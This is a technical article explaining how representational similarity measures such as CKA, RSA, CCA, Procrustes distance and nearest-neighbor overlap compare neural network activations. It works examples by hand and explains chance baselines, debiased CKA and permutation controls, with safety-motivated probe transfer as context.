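# Separating shared baseline structure from meaningful signal in representational similarity comparisons

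## What similarity scores compare, and what counts as a baseline

Representational similarity measures are statistics that compare the internal activity of two neural networks. A researcher feeds the same inputs to both, records the numbers each network computes on the way to its output, and reduces the two recordings to one score, which usually runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for a perfect match. Neuroscientists developed the approach to compare brain recordings with one another and with computer models. Machine-learning researchers now use it to compare layers, training runs, architectures and whole families of language models. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) cites a catalog of more than thirty measures.

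Safety researchers care about these scores because a high score seems to imply that two models represent the world alike. If they do, a feature found in one model should also exist in the other, and a tool built on that feature should carry over. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) argues that if different language models have similar feature spaces, techniques such as steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior, may transfer between models through some transformation. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) makes the same argument and extends it to "cross-scale safety interventions", meaning fixes that carry over between small and large models.

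A probe for deception (a simple classifier that reads the property off a model's activations) takes labeled examples to build and usually has to be rebuilt for every new model, so being able to transfer one between models would be useful. The direct evidence that this works is mixed. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which directions mapped across model families changed behavior about as much as random directions did. The paper's own mapped directions worked well once the map was fitted on the right prompts. We therefore need to know what a similarity score measures, and what it would be if the two models shared nothing of interest.

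### From activations to a table of inputs

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, its activations. In Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, that list has 4,096 entries at each of 32 layers. To build a representation matrix, X, researchers run n inputs through the model and stack the n lists from one layer, with one row per input and one column per dimension. A text prompt has many tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a separate list for each, so researchers must also decide how to get a single list per prompt. Armstrong and colleagues keep the list for the last token, while other researchers average the lists for all tokens.

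The second model gives a second matrix, Y. Its rows match the rows of X because both models process the same inputs, but its columns don't match the columns of X. Dimension 17 of one model, for example, has no counterpart in the other, and the models may have different numbers of dimensions, so we can't simply correlate the two matrices entry by entry.

The usual way around this is to compare inputs with each other within each model. The inner products between all pairs of rows of X form an n × n table called the Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ. An entry is large when two inputs push the activations in the same direction. The second model's Gram matrix, L = YYᵀ, is also n × n, whatever the model's width, and its entries refer to the same pairs of inputs. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the most popular measures as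 variants of this method, which builds a table of similarities for each model and then measures how similar the tables are.

Once the dimensions are gone, the comparison depends entirely on which inputs went into the table. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured this effect with speech models and the vowels of fifteen languages. When they swapped the vowel categories but kept their number fixed, the gap between two representations changed by 0.146 on average, which is more than the 0.0545 gap they were trying to measure.

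### Five measures and what each one ignores

Choosing a similarity measure means choosing which differences to ignore. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to a representation never changes the score. The main transformations in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) are reordering the columns, rotating or reflecting the cloud of points, rescaling it uniformly, shifting it by a constant, and applying any invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions and squeeze others.

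Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into deep learning. First subtract from each column its mean over the inputs. Then form K and L and compute

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. Kornblith and colleagues point out that ⟨K, L⟩ also equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of squared inner products between every column of X and every column of Y. The same quantity therefore measures both agreement about pairs of inputs and covariance between dimensions. Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling either representation does not change CKA, but stretching one direction relative to the others does. CKA includes all pairs of inputs, near and far,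 and gives the most weight to those with large inner products.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the neuroscientists' version, and it starts from distances. Let D hold the distance between every pair of rows of X, and E the same for Y. Then

RSA(X, Y) = correlation between the upper triangles of D and E

The correlation is usually Spearman's, which compares ranks, so the score depends on how similarly the two models rank the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs from most to least alike. RSA is a family of measures, because the analyst chooses both the distance and the correlation. With Euclidean distance and rank correlation, the score doesn't change under rotation, shifts, uniform scaling or any other transformation that preserves the order of the distances. Like CKA, RSA uses all pairs of inputs.

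Procrustes distance is the most literal of the measures. Lay one cloud of points over the other, turn it until it fits as well as it can, and measure the mismatch that remains:

d(X, Y) = minimum over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

where Q ranges over rotations and reflections. Zero is a perfect fit. The analyst centers both matrices first, brings them to the same number of columns, and usually scales them to the same size, since otherwise a difference in overall scale counts as mismatch. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the distance into a score by taking 1 − d/‖Y‖. Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, which makes it safe for clustering models. CKA does not, although Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, show that its arccosine does.

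Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is far more permissive. It looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the one before, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations:

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

with p the smaller of the two widths. Two common variants, SVCCA and PWCCA, drop or down-weight directions in which the activations hardly vary. Plain CCA ignores every invertible linear map, and there is an argument for doing so: if the next layer begins with a linear step, a change to its weights can undo any such map, and the network's output stays the same.

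Kornblith and colleagues object that invertible linear maps do affect gradient descent. It learns high-variance directions first, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions. CCA discards this information. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that if a measure ignores all invertible linear maps, then any two full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs get the same score when compared with the same third representation. For example, plain CCA cannot distinguish a model's full-rank, 4,096-dimensional representations of 1,000 prompts from noise.

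Mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN) drops the long distances altogether. For each input i, let N(i) be its k nearest neighbors in the first model and M(i) its k nearest neighbors in the second. Then

mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

mKNN stays the same as long as each input keeps the same nearest neighbors, even if the rest of the space is badly distorted. Whether a score measures local or global structure matters a good deal in the dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a common representation as they grow.

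### Four prompts, worked by hand

In an example set of four prompts, two ask how to hurt somebody and two are about computers. Two of the four contain the word "kill". Two imaginary models have only two dimensions each, the first for harm and the second for the word "kill".

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbor? | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
| How do I poison my neighbor? | (3, −2) | (2, −3) |
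| How do I kill a frozen process? | (−3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| How do I stop a frozen process? | (−3, −2) | (−2, −3) |

Both models encode both properties, but model A separates the prompts more by harm, and model B separates them more by the verb. The columns already have mean zero, so they don't need centering.

CKA is computed from each model's Gram matrix, whose first row holds the inner products of the first prompt with all four prompts. That row is 13, 5, −5 and −13 in model A, and 13, −5, 5 and −13 in model B. Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 169 − 25 − 25 + 169 = 288. The other three rows give the same, for a total of 1,152. The same calculation between each matrix and itself gives 4 × (169 + 25 + 25 + 169) = 1,552. CKA is therefore 1,152/1,552, or 0.74.

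RSA compares the distances between prompts in one model with those in the other. In model A, prompts with the same intent are 4 apart, prompts with the same wording ("kill" or no "kill") are 6 apart, and prompts that share neither are about 7.2 apart. In model B, the 4 and the 6 are swapped. There are two pairs of each kind, so the tied ranks are 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5. Relative to the average rank of 3.5, the same-intent pairs are at −2 in model A and 0 in model B, the same-wording pairs are at 0 and −2, and the rest are at 2 in both. Over all six pairs, the products of these deviations sum to 8 and their squares sum to 16 in each model, so Spearman's correlation is 8/16, or 0.50.

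With k = 1, mKNN is the fraction of prompts that have the same nearest neighbor in both models. In model A, each prompt's nearest neighbor shares its intent, and in model B, it shares its wording. The neighbors never coincide, so the score is 0.

CCA is 1 because shrinking model A's first dimension by a third and stretching its second by a half reproduces model B exactly. For Procrustes, no rotation brings model A's points closer to model B's than they already are. Each of the four prompts is off by 1 in both dimensions, so the score is 1 − √(8/52), or 0.61.

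| Measure | What it ignores | What it looks at | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map, shifts | all inputs | 1.00 |
| CKA | rotation, shifts, uniform scale | all pairs | 0.74 |
| Procrustes, as a score | rotation; shifts, after centering | all positions | 0.61 |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | whatever keeps distances in order | all pairs | 0.50 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | whatever keeps nearest neighbors | near neighbors only | 0.00 |

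One pair of models, then, and scores from one end of the scale to the other. None of them is an error.

### When RSA and CKA are the same measure

The gap between RSA's 0.50 and CKA's 0.74 comes from different choices within one method. Williams proves that RSA and linear CKA give the same score when the analyst uses squared Euclidean distances, centers the distance tables, and compares them by cosine instead of by rank.

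The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the Gram matrix. Centering the table of squared distances subtracts the row and column means and adds back the overall mean. This removes any term that is constant along a row or column, including Kᵢᵢ and Kⱼⱼ, and leaves −2 times the centered Gram matrix. The factor of −2 appears for both models, so it cancels in the cosine.

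On the four prompts, this procedure gives 0.74, as it must. Without centering, it gives 0.91. Distances are never negative, so two uncentered distance tables always point in somewhat similar directions. Williams gives a minimal example with three inputs in a plane, where CKA is 0 but uncentered RSA is about 1/3, the lowest value possible for three points. The proof does not cover rank-based RSA. A report that "RSA was 0.8" is therefore nearly useless unless it also states the procedure used.

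### Why a score does not count features

None of the five formulas is defined in terms of features. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives the closest interpretation to one based on features, in which CKA and CCA both measure how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree, on average, over many tasks. This average doesn't show whether a particular probe will transfer between models, because two models can agree on most readouts but disagree on the one for deception.

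A low score can also mislead, because networks that represent the same features can score low. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. They write the activations as y = Az, where z lists the features and A compresses them into fewer dimensions. Given enough inputs, and features that are uncorrelated and equally variable, RSA and CKA both equal the cosine between the two networks' AᵀA matrices, so the score depends only on how the networks compress the features. If two networks compress the same n features into m dimensions in unrelated random ways, the expected score is roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. For ten thousand shared features in a thousand dimensions, that is about 0.1. In simulations, pairs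 with only partly overlapping features outscored pairs with identical features, because the identical pairs packed their features more tightly. Real networks with similar architectures may compress their features in related ways, and Liu and colleagues exclude that case from the estimate.

The choice of measure may matter less than the toy example suggests. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that if two networks match up to a linear map and a shift at two adjacent layers, then every unit the task needs at the earlier layer must match a single unit of the other network, up to scale. This is because the nonlinearity between the layers acts on each unit separately, so misaligned units would put its kinks in different places, which no linear map can correct. On hard enough tasks, a permissive measure and a strict one should then agree. But the theorem assumes an exact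 match (softer versions allow small errors), and it covers the whole layer only if the task needs every unit. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, it applies to the hidden units and attention heads inside each block, but not to the coordinates of the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds. Armstrong and colleagues, like many others, look for their directions in the residual stream.

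### Three questions inside one number

It is hard to tell whether a CKA score of 0.74 between two real models is high, because similarity scores have no natural units, as Khaous and Wisniewski observe. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) say that no general ground truth exists either. For *ReSi*, their benchmark of 24 measures, they had to create one by training models with known differences (on correct labels or on random ones, for example) or by checking the scores against differences in the models' predictions.

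Most researchers have no such yardstick, but they can compute the score for a case that lacks the relation of interest and keeps everything else. This case is a null model, and its score is the reference point. However, researchers mean different things by "the relation of interest", and a single score mixes at least three of these relations.

Shuffling how the rows of the two matrices are paired, while leaving the rows themselves unchanged, tests whether the representations are related beyond chance. Gröger and colleagues argue that a score can't be interpreted without a baseline of this kind, and the results for the four prompts support them. Over all 24 ways of pairing the rows, CKA averages 0.58. Eight pairings score higher than the true one, and four of those reach 1. Four inputs are very few, but real comparisons have the same problem when the dimensions far outnumber the inputs. *From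 Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between unrelated random representations with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, and 0.001 after a correction for the bias.

An untrained network with the same architecture, the same inputs and random weights is the null model for testing whether two networks are more similar than their inputs and architecture alone would make them. Shuffling can't test this because it destroys the effect of the inputs along with everything else. Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with noise, and found a CKA of 0.99. The CKA between a trained network and its own fine-tuned copy was only 0.95.

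Khaous and Wisniewski show that the apparent benefit of training depends heavily on the baseline. They used RSA to score how well each system's layout of vowels matched the measured acoustics. Trained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90, while untrained networks scored 0.50, so training seems to have added a great deal. But spectral features computed by formula, without any learning, scored 0.85.

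Two trained language models can score far above chance, and far above their untrained versions, while having little in common except vocabulary. Suppose a third model, C, receives the same four prompts and registers only the word "kill" and nothing about harm, so that its activations are (0, 3) or (0, −3). Its CKA with model A is 0.41. With a thousand prompts, 250 of each kind, the score stays at 0.41 while the average over shuffled pairings drops to about 0.001. The similarity is beyond statistical doubt, but it comes entirely from both models registering the word "kill".

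The reference point for this question is a lexical baseline, the similarity that the words alone produce. Alternatively, the researcher can use covariate adjustment, which regresses word overlap out of each model's table before the tables are compared. Models A and C then can't be compared, because model C's table is empty once the verb is removed. For models A and B, the adjusted CKA rises from 0.74 to 1 because only harm remains in both tables, so a control can raise a score as well as lower it. The concern also applies beyond toy models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found, in nine language models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, that sharing a word form produced more overlap in activations than sharing a meaning.

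Whether the similarity that a control removes is trivial depends on the research question. Similarity between untrained networks is a nuisance to someone studying what networks learn from training. An engineer who only wants to carry a direction from one model to another may not care where the similarity came from, as long as the map carries that direction accurately. Shared vocabulary would be the main finding in a study of how models store words, but it is a confound in a study of harm. A probe for the word "kill" would transfer easily from model A to models B and C, but it would not be a probe for harm in any of them.

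## Why unrelated representations score above zero

When there are many dimensions and few inputs, chance can account for nearly all of a CKA score, so we need to measure its contribution before asking whether the score comes from shared words or a shared architecture. For example, two tables of independent random numbers, each with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, have a CKA of about 0.8. Comparing two mid-sized language models on a thousand prompts involves tables of roughly this size.

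### Squares do not cancel

CKA's numerator sums the squared inner products between the columns of X and those of Y. Dividing each inner product by n − 1 turns it into a sample covariance and leaves CKA unchanged, because the same factor appears in the denominator. If X and Y are independent, each sample covariance is zero on average, but in a finite sample it usually falls somewhat above or below zero. Squaring makes these deviations positive, so they add up instead of canceling.

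Gröger and colleagues calculate how large the sum gets. Suppose that the inputs are independent draws and that the columns are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. Take one column of X, with entries xᵢ, and one column of Y, with entries yᵢ. Their sample covariance c satisfies

(n − 1)c = Σxᵢyᵢ − (Σxᵢ)(Σyᵢ)/n

where the subtracted term comes from centering. Squaring the right-hand side leaves three terms to average:

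- (Σxᵢyᵢ)² contains n² products of the form xᵢyᵢxⱼyⱼ. Those with i ≠ j average zero because different inputs are independent, and the n products with i = j average one, so the total is n.
- The cross term, −(2/n)(Σxᵢyᵢ)(Σxⱼ)(Σyₖ), survives only where i, j and k are the same input. That happens n times, which gives −2.
- (Σxᵢ)²(Σyᵢ)²/n² averages n × n/n², or 1.

Together they make n − 1. Dividing by (n − 1)² gives an average c² of 1/(n − 1), and there are d_x × d_y pairs of columns, so

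expected sum of squared covariances = d_x d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs, a typical chance covariance between two columns is about 0.03, too small to suggest a relationship. But two 4,096-dimensional representations have almost 17 million pairs of columns, and their squared covariances add up to about 16,400.

The denominator of CKA contains the same sum for each representation compared with itself. In that sum, the 4,096 variances contribute about 4,100, and chance covariances between different columns contribute another 16,400. CKA is therefore about 16,400/20,500, or 0.8. In general, two unrelated Gaussian representations of width d score about d/(d + n). *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives the version for unequal widths, 1/√((1 + n/d_x)(1 + n/d_y)). Gröger and colleagues describe the baseline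 as growing in proportion to d/n, which holds while d is small compared with n. As d increases further, the baseline levels off toward 1.

The score of 0.8 comes entirely from the diagonals of the two models' Gram matrices, where each input is compared with itself. At width 4,096, an input's inner product with itself is about 4,096, while its inner product with any other input is typically about 64, positive or negative. The diagonal has only 1,024 of each matrix's million entries, but it accounts for 80% of the sum of squares. When corresponding entries of the two matrices are multiplied, the off-diagonal products cancel on average, but the diagonal products add up because both entries are large and positive.

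The baseline also inflates the score when two representations are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of representations that mix a shared random signal with separate noise, in a proportion that fixes the true CKA (its value with unlimited inputs). They prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1 whatever the true value is. In this setup, a baseline b and a true value t give a measured score of about b + (1 − b)t. For 1,024 inputs, this formula gives the following values.

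| Width of both models | Measured CKA, true value 0 | Measured CKA, true value 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Wide models therefore all get high, nearly identical scores, so a real difference in similarity shrinks to a few hundredths. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match raises the reported score further.

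### Effective dimension sets the baseline

Real activations don't look like this noise. Their columns are correlated, and a few directions may carry most of the variance. For such data, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

chance baseline of CKA = √(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, which counts the directions that carry most of a representation's variance. If the variances along its principal directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

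PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If r directions share the variance equally, PR is r. If one direction holds half the variance and 4,095 others split the rest evenly, PR is about 4. PR also equals the square of the sum of the centered Gram matrix's diagonal, divided by the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

The formula comes from averaging CKA over all shuffles of L. Shuffling moves the entries of L without changing them, so the denominator of CKA stays fixed. Let T_K and T_L be the diagonal sums of K and L. Over all shuffles, each diagonal cell of L averages T_L/n. The rows of a centered table sum to zero, so every other cell averages −T_L/(n(n − 1)). For the same reason, the off-diagonal cells of K sum to −T_K. Multiplying K by the averaged L cell by cell and summing gives T_K T_L/n + T_K T_L/(n(n − 1)), which equals T_K T_L/(n − 1). Dividing by the two norms turns each diagonal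 sum into the square root of a participation ratio. Statisticians have known this result since the 1990s for the RV coefficient, an older name for linear CKA.

For the four prompts worked by hand earlier, each model's variances are in the ratio 36 to 16. PR is therefore 52²/(36² + 16²), or 1.74, and the baseline is 1.74/3, or 0.58. This baseline exactly equals the average over the 24 pairings.

The formula uses the effective dimension and the number of inputs, not the nominal width. Two 4,096-dimensional layers, each with an effective dimension of 50, have a baseline of 50/1,023, or about 0.05, on 1,024 inputs. Gaussian noise of the same width has an effective dimension of 819 on those inputs, which gives the earlier baseline of 0.8 (819/1,023). With only 200 inputs, an effective dimension of 50 gives a baseline of about 0.25. The effective dimension must be computed with the same inputs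 and preprocessing as the score.

Gröger and colleagues compared image models within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, whose members differ only in width. On 1,024 images, the upper edge of the permutation null rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88. Presumably the wider members of a family also spread their variance over more directions, in which case width stands in for effective dimension, though it need not do so between families. Effective dimension is easy to compute from one model at a time, so a researcher can forecast the baseline before comparing any models. Shi and colleagues did this layer by layer for four families of language models.

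### Chance scores of the other measures

For mKNN, the baseline is k/(n − 1). If two representations are unrelated, an input's k neighbors in one are a random draw from the other n − 1 inputs relative to the second, so each has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbor there. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the baseline is about 0.01, regardless of width or effective dimension. Gröger and colleagues point out that the analyst chooses k and can hold it constant across experiments, whereas the architecture determines the number of dimensions.

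The mKNN baseline falls as the number of inputs grows. Shi and colleagues discuss fourteen scientific comparisons with between 123 and 10,000 paired samples each. At k = 10, the baseline is about 0.08 for the smallest comparison and 0.001 for the largest, so their raw mKNN scores aren't comparable. For the four prompts with k = 1, the baseline is 1/3, so the score of 0 for models A and B was below chance.

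RSA with rank correlation has an average chance score of exactly zero. It uses only the upper triangle of each distance table, so no input is compared with itself. Under shuffling, each pair of inputs is equally likely to be matched with any pair, so the correlation averages to zero. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the RSA score of independent representations stayed near zero at every width. But Williams proved that one variant of RSA equals linear CKA, so that variant must have the same baseline as CKA.

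Procrustes scores rise with width, even for unrelated representations. When dimensions far outnumber inputs, random vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a rotation can map any such set almost exactly onto any other.

For unrelated data, Gröger and colleagues find that the mean CCA correlation peaks when the width d is about equal to the number of inputs n, then falls as n/d. It falls because CCA can match the data perfectly along only about n directions, while the mean is taken over all d. PWCCA rises to its maximum as width grows and stays there. SVCCA changes little with width because it first projects both representations onto a small, fixed number of directions.

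### How debiased CKA removes self-similarity

CKA's problem comes from the diagonal, so the remedy is to remove it. CKA's numerator estimates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the average, over independently drawn pairs of inputs, of the pair's centered similarity in one model times its centered similarity in the other. The ordinary estimate averages over all n² cells of the table, but n of those cells compare an input with itself. Chun and colleagues show that these cells add a bias that shrinks only as 1/n.

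Blanking the diagonal isn't quite enough. Centering subtracts means, and each mean includes the inputs being compared, so some overlap returns. The unbiased estimator, which Le Song and colleagues derived in 2012, averages only over sets of distinct inputs. Let K and L now be the uncentered Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. Then

HSIC_u = [A − 2B/(n − 2) + C/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

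- A is the sum of the products of matching cells, and measures agreement over pairs of different inputs.
- B multiplies each input's row total in K by its row total in L and adds these up. Subtracting it does the work of centering, since it removes agreement that arises because some inputs have high similarity to everything.
- C is the grand total of K times the grand total of L. It restores the overall mean, which the subtraction of B removes twice.

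Debiased CKA divides the HSIC_u between the two models by the square root of the product of each model's HSIC_u with itself. It can be negative, which is a useful sign that zero is a meaningful baseline for the score.

For the four prompts, A is 476, B is 676 and C is 2,704, so the bracket comes to 250.7. The same calculation for each model with itself gives 650.7, so debiased CKA is 0.39 instead of 0.74. Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA averages exactly zero over random pairings, with variance 2/(n(n − 3)), regardless of the effective dimensions. With four inputs, the standard deviation is 0.71, so a score of 0.39 is not evidence that the models are similar. The standard deviation falls to 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs.

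### Debiasing on brain data

Neuroscientists have the problem in an acute form, because scanner time is expensive and a scan yields many measurements per image. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, began with pure noise. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA climbed with the number of columns, and debiased CKA stayed at zero. (By the formula for unequal widths, the climb runs from 0.07 to 0.71. It can't go higher while one matrix stays at 1,024 columns.)

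They then compared two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. The functional MRI data covered three participants' responses to 720 images, and the magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which record the brain's magnetic fields, covered another three participants' responses to 1,854 images. They ran each comparison three times, once with the images and responses correctly paired, once with the responses shuffled, and once with random numbers in place of the responses.

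Under ordinary CKA, the MRI data scored only slightly higher with the true pairing than with the shuffled one, and the MEG data scored the same either way. Random numbers also scored high. After debiasing, the shuffled and random data scored zero, as did the correctly paired MEG data, while the correctly paired MRI data kept a small positive score. The familiar finding that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers appeared only in the debiased scores.

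Ordinary CKA could mislead here because the brain regions differ in size. The primary visual cortex had 997 measured points on average, and the left face-selective area had 112. With 720 images, random numbers in place of the larger region's data would score about twice as high against any given layer as random numbers in place of the smaller region's. A researcher could easily mistake this difference in scores for a finding about vision.

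Under the exact baseline, the average shuffled score depends only on the effective dimensions of the two representations, so any data with the same effective dimensions would give the same average score, whether or not they resemble brain responses. Random numbers score differently from shuffled recordings because they spread their variance more evenly. This explanation is simpler than Murphy and colleagues' suggestion that the high shuffled scores reflect a general pattern typical of brain responses, to which ordinary CKA is sensitive.

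### What debiasing leaves in place

Debiased CKA corrects only for having few inputs. On a thousand prompts, it barely changes the 0.41 score that the word "kill" produces between models A and C.

There is also an error in the opposite direction, which arises when researchers record only some of a system's units. Murphy and colleagues took the zero scores on random matrices to mean that debiasing had cured CKA's sensitivity to the number of features. Chun and colleagues show that this holds only when the true similarity is zero. Otherwise, debiased CKA comes out too low, by a factor of about

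1/√((1 + (γ_x − 1)/Q_x)(1 + (γ_y − 1)/Q_y))

where Q is the number of recorded units and γ the effective dimension of the full population. For two identical populations with an effective dimension of 300 and 200 recorded units from each, a perfect match of 1 shows up as 0.40.

The cause is again self-similarity, this time among units. The denominator compares each recording with itself, so it includes each unit's similarity to itself, which makes it too large. The numerator compares different units from two populations, so it has no such terms. Chun and colleagues therefore compute the denominator only from pairs of distinct units (columns), just as Song's estimator uses only pairs of distinct rows.

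Electrode recordings from two monkeys viewing photographs provided a partial test of the correction, because two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of the same animal should match perfectly on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both well below 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the corrected estimate stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the corrected estimate was about 0.6 for the primary visual cortex (V1), 0.45 for the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex, which responds to whole objects.

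These numbers changed how Chun and colleagues interpreted comparisons with artificial networks. The networks matched the inferior temporal cortex less well than they matched V1, but the two monkeys also matched each other less well in the inferior temporal cortex, by a similar factor. Relative to the match between monkeys, the networks did about equally well in all three regions, so their lower score in the inferior temporal cortex does not by itself show that they fail to capture later vision.

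The correction is a poor default for language models, though, because researchers usually record every unit in a layer, so there are no missing units to correct for. Gröger and colleagues tested it on simulated representations with a shared signal and independent noise in every column. The corrected score stayed near its maximum at all widths, far above debiased CKA, because the correction treats the columns as a sample from an infinite population, in which independent noise would average out and leave only the signal. In a complete layer, the noise is part of the representation, so debiased CKA is the better choice. The correction becomes relevant when someone compares a random subset of a layer's neurons to save memory.

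## How to run a permutation control, and what it cannot remove

Debiasing works only for measures whose bias someone has already worked out, and it doesn't show how far above zero chance alone can push a score. A permutation control avoids both problems by producing chance scores from the data themselves. It works for any similarity measure, and Gröger and colleagues set it out as a short procedure:

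1. Fix the inputs, the layers, the preprocessing and the similarity measure. Compute the observed score, s, with the rows of X and Y correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random and leave X alone, so that each row of X now sits next to the activations for some random input. Compute the score again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are K shuffled scores. Together they form the permutation null.
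4. Sort the shuffled scores and the observed score into one list, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the false-positive rate the researcher accepts. With α = 0.05 and K = 200, τ is the 191st of 201 scores.
5. Compute the p-value and the calibrated score:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at or above s) / (K + 1)

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

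Here s_max is the highest value the measure can take, which is 1 for CKA. With a threshold of 0.55, an observed score of 0.62 gives 0.07/0.45, or about 0.16, and an observed score of 0.54 gives 0 because it is below the threshold.

The earlier example justifies the division. With a baseline b and a true similarity t, the measured score s was about b + (1 − b)t. Solving for t gives (s − b)/(1 − b), which is the calibrated score with the null's average in place of its upper edge. Using the upper edge makes the result slightly lower and sets weak similarities to zero.

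*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the average shuffled score and reports the difference, partly because the difference doesn't depend on α. Gröger and colleagues found that subtraction also works, but that dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores can mislead when their distribution is skewed.

The procedure takes little compute for CKA, RSA and mKNN, because shuffling only relabels the rows and columns of a table that the researcher has already computed. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles of linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. CCA and Procrustes take more compute because they need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle. In Gröger and colleagues' tests, the threshold stabilized after about 50 shuffles, and the calibrated scores of unrelated data stabilized after 100 to 200, so they recommend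 at least 200.

### What the p-value measures

The added 1 in the p-value counts the true pairing, which is one of the possible pairings. If the models are unrelated, each of the K + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the observed score is the highest with probability 1/(K + 1). This is also the lowest possible p-value, however high the observed score is. With 200 shuffles, it is 1/201, or about 0.005.

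Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that genetics software often left out the added 1 and reported p-values of exactly zero. This does little harm at the 5% level, where 200 shuffles give 5.5% false positives. At the 0.1% level, 200 shuffles give 0.5%, five times the intended rate. If a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if no gene has a real effect, and correcting for multiple tests leaves those zeros unchanged. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, so with 200 shuffles about five unrelated pairs would get a p-value of zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula with the added 1 is exact, and notes that adding the unshuffled data to the list of permutations has the same effect.

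With very few inputs, more shuffles don't help. The four prompts can be paired in only 24 ways, and 12 of those pairings score at least as high as the true one, so p is 0.5. Even a perfect match would give a p of 4/24, or about 0.17, because four of the pairings would have the same perfect score.

With many inputs, two models can have almost no similarity and still get a tiny p-value. For debiased CKA on 1,024 inputs, a score of only 0.01 is seven standard deviations above chance and will normally exceed the score from every shuffle. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models and found statistically significant similarity in every pair. Most pairs had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles, so the p-values were of little use for telling pairs apart.

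The p-value doesn't measure size because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score keeps the order and the p-value the same, but it changes the calibrated score from 0.16 to 0.12 in the example above. The calibrated score measures size only in the units of the chosen measure, so a calibrated CKA of 0.16 isn't comparable with a calibrated mKNN of 0.16.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

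Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Some pairs of layers will score above average by chance, and reporting only the highest score favors those pairs.

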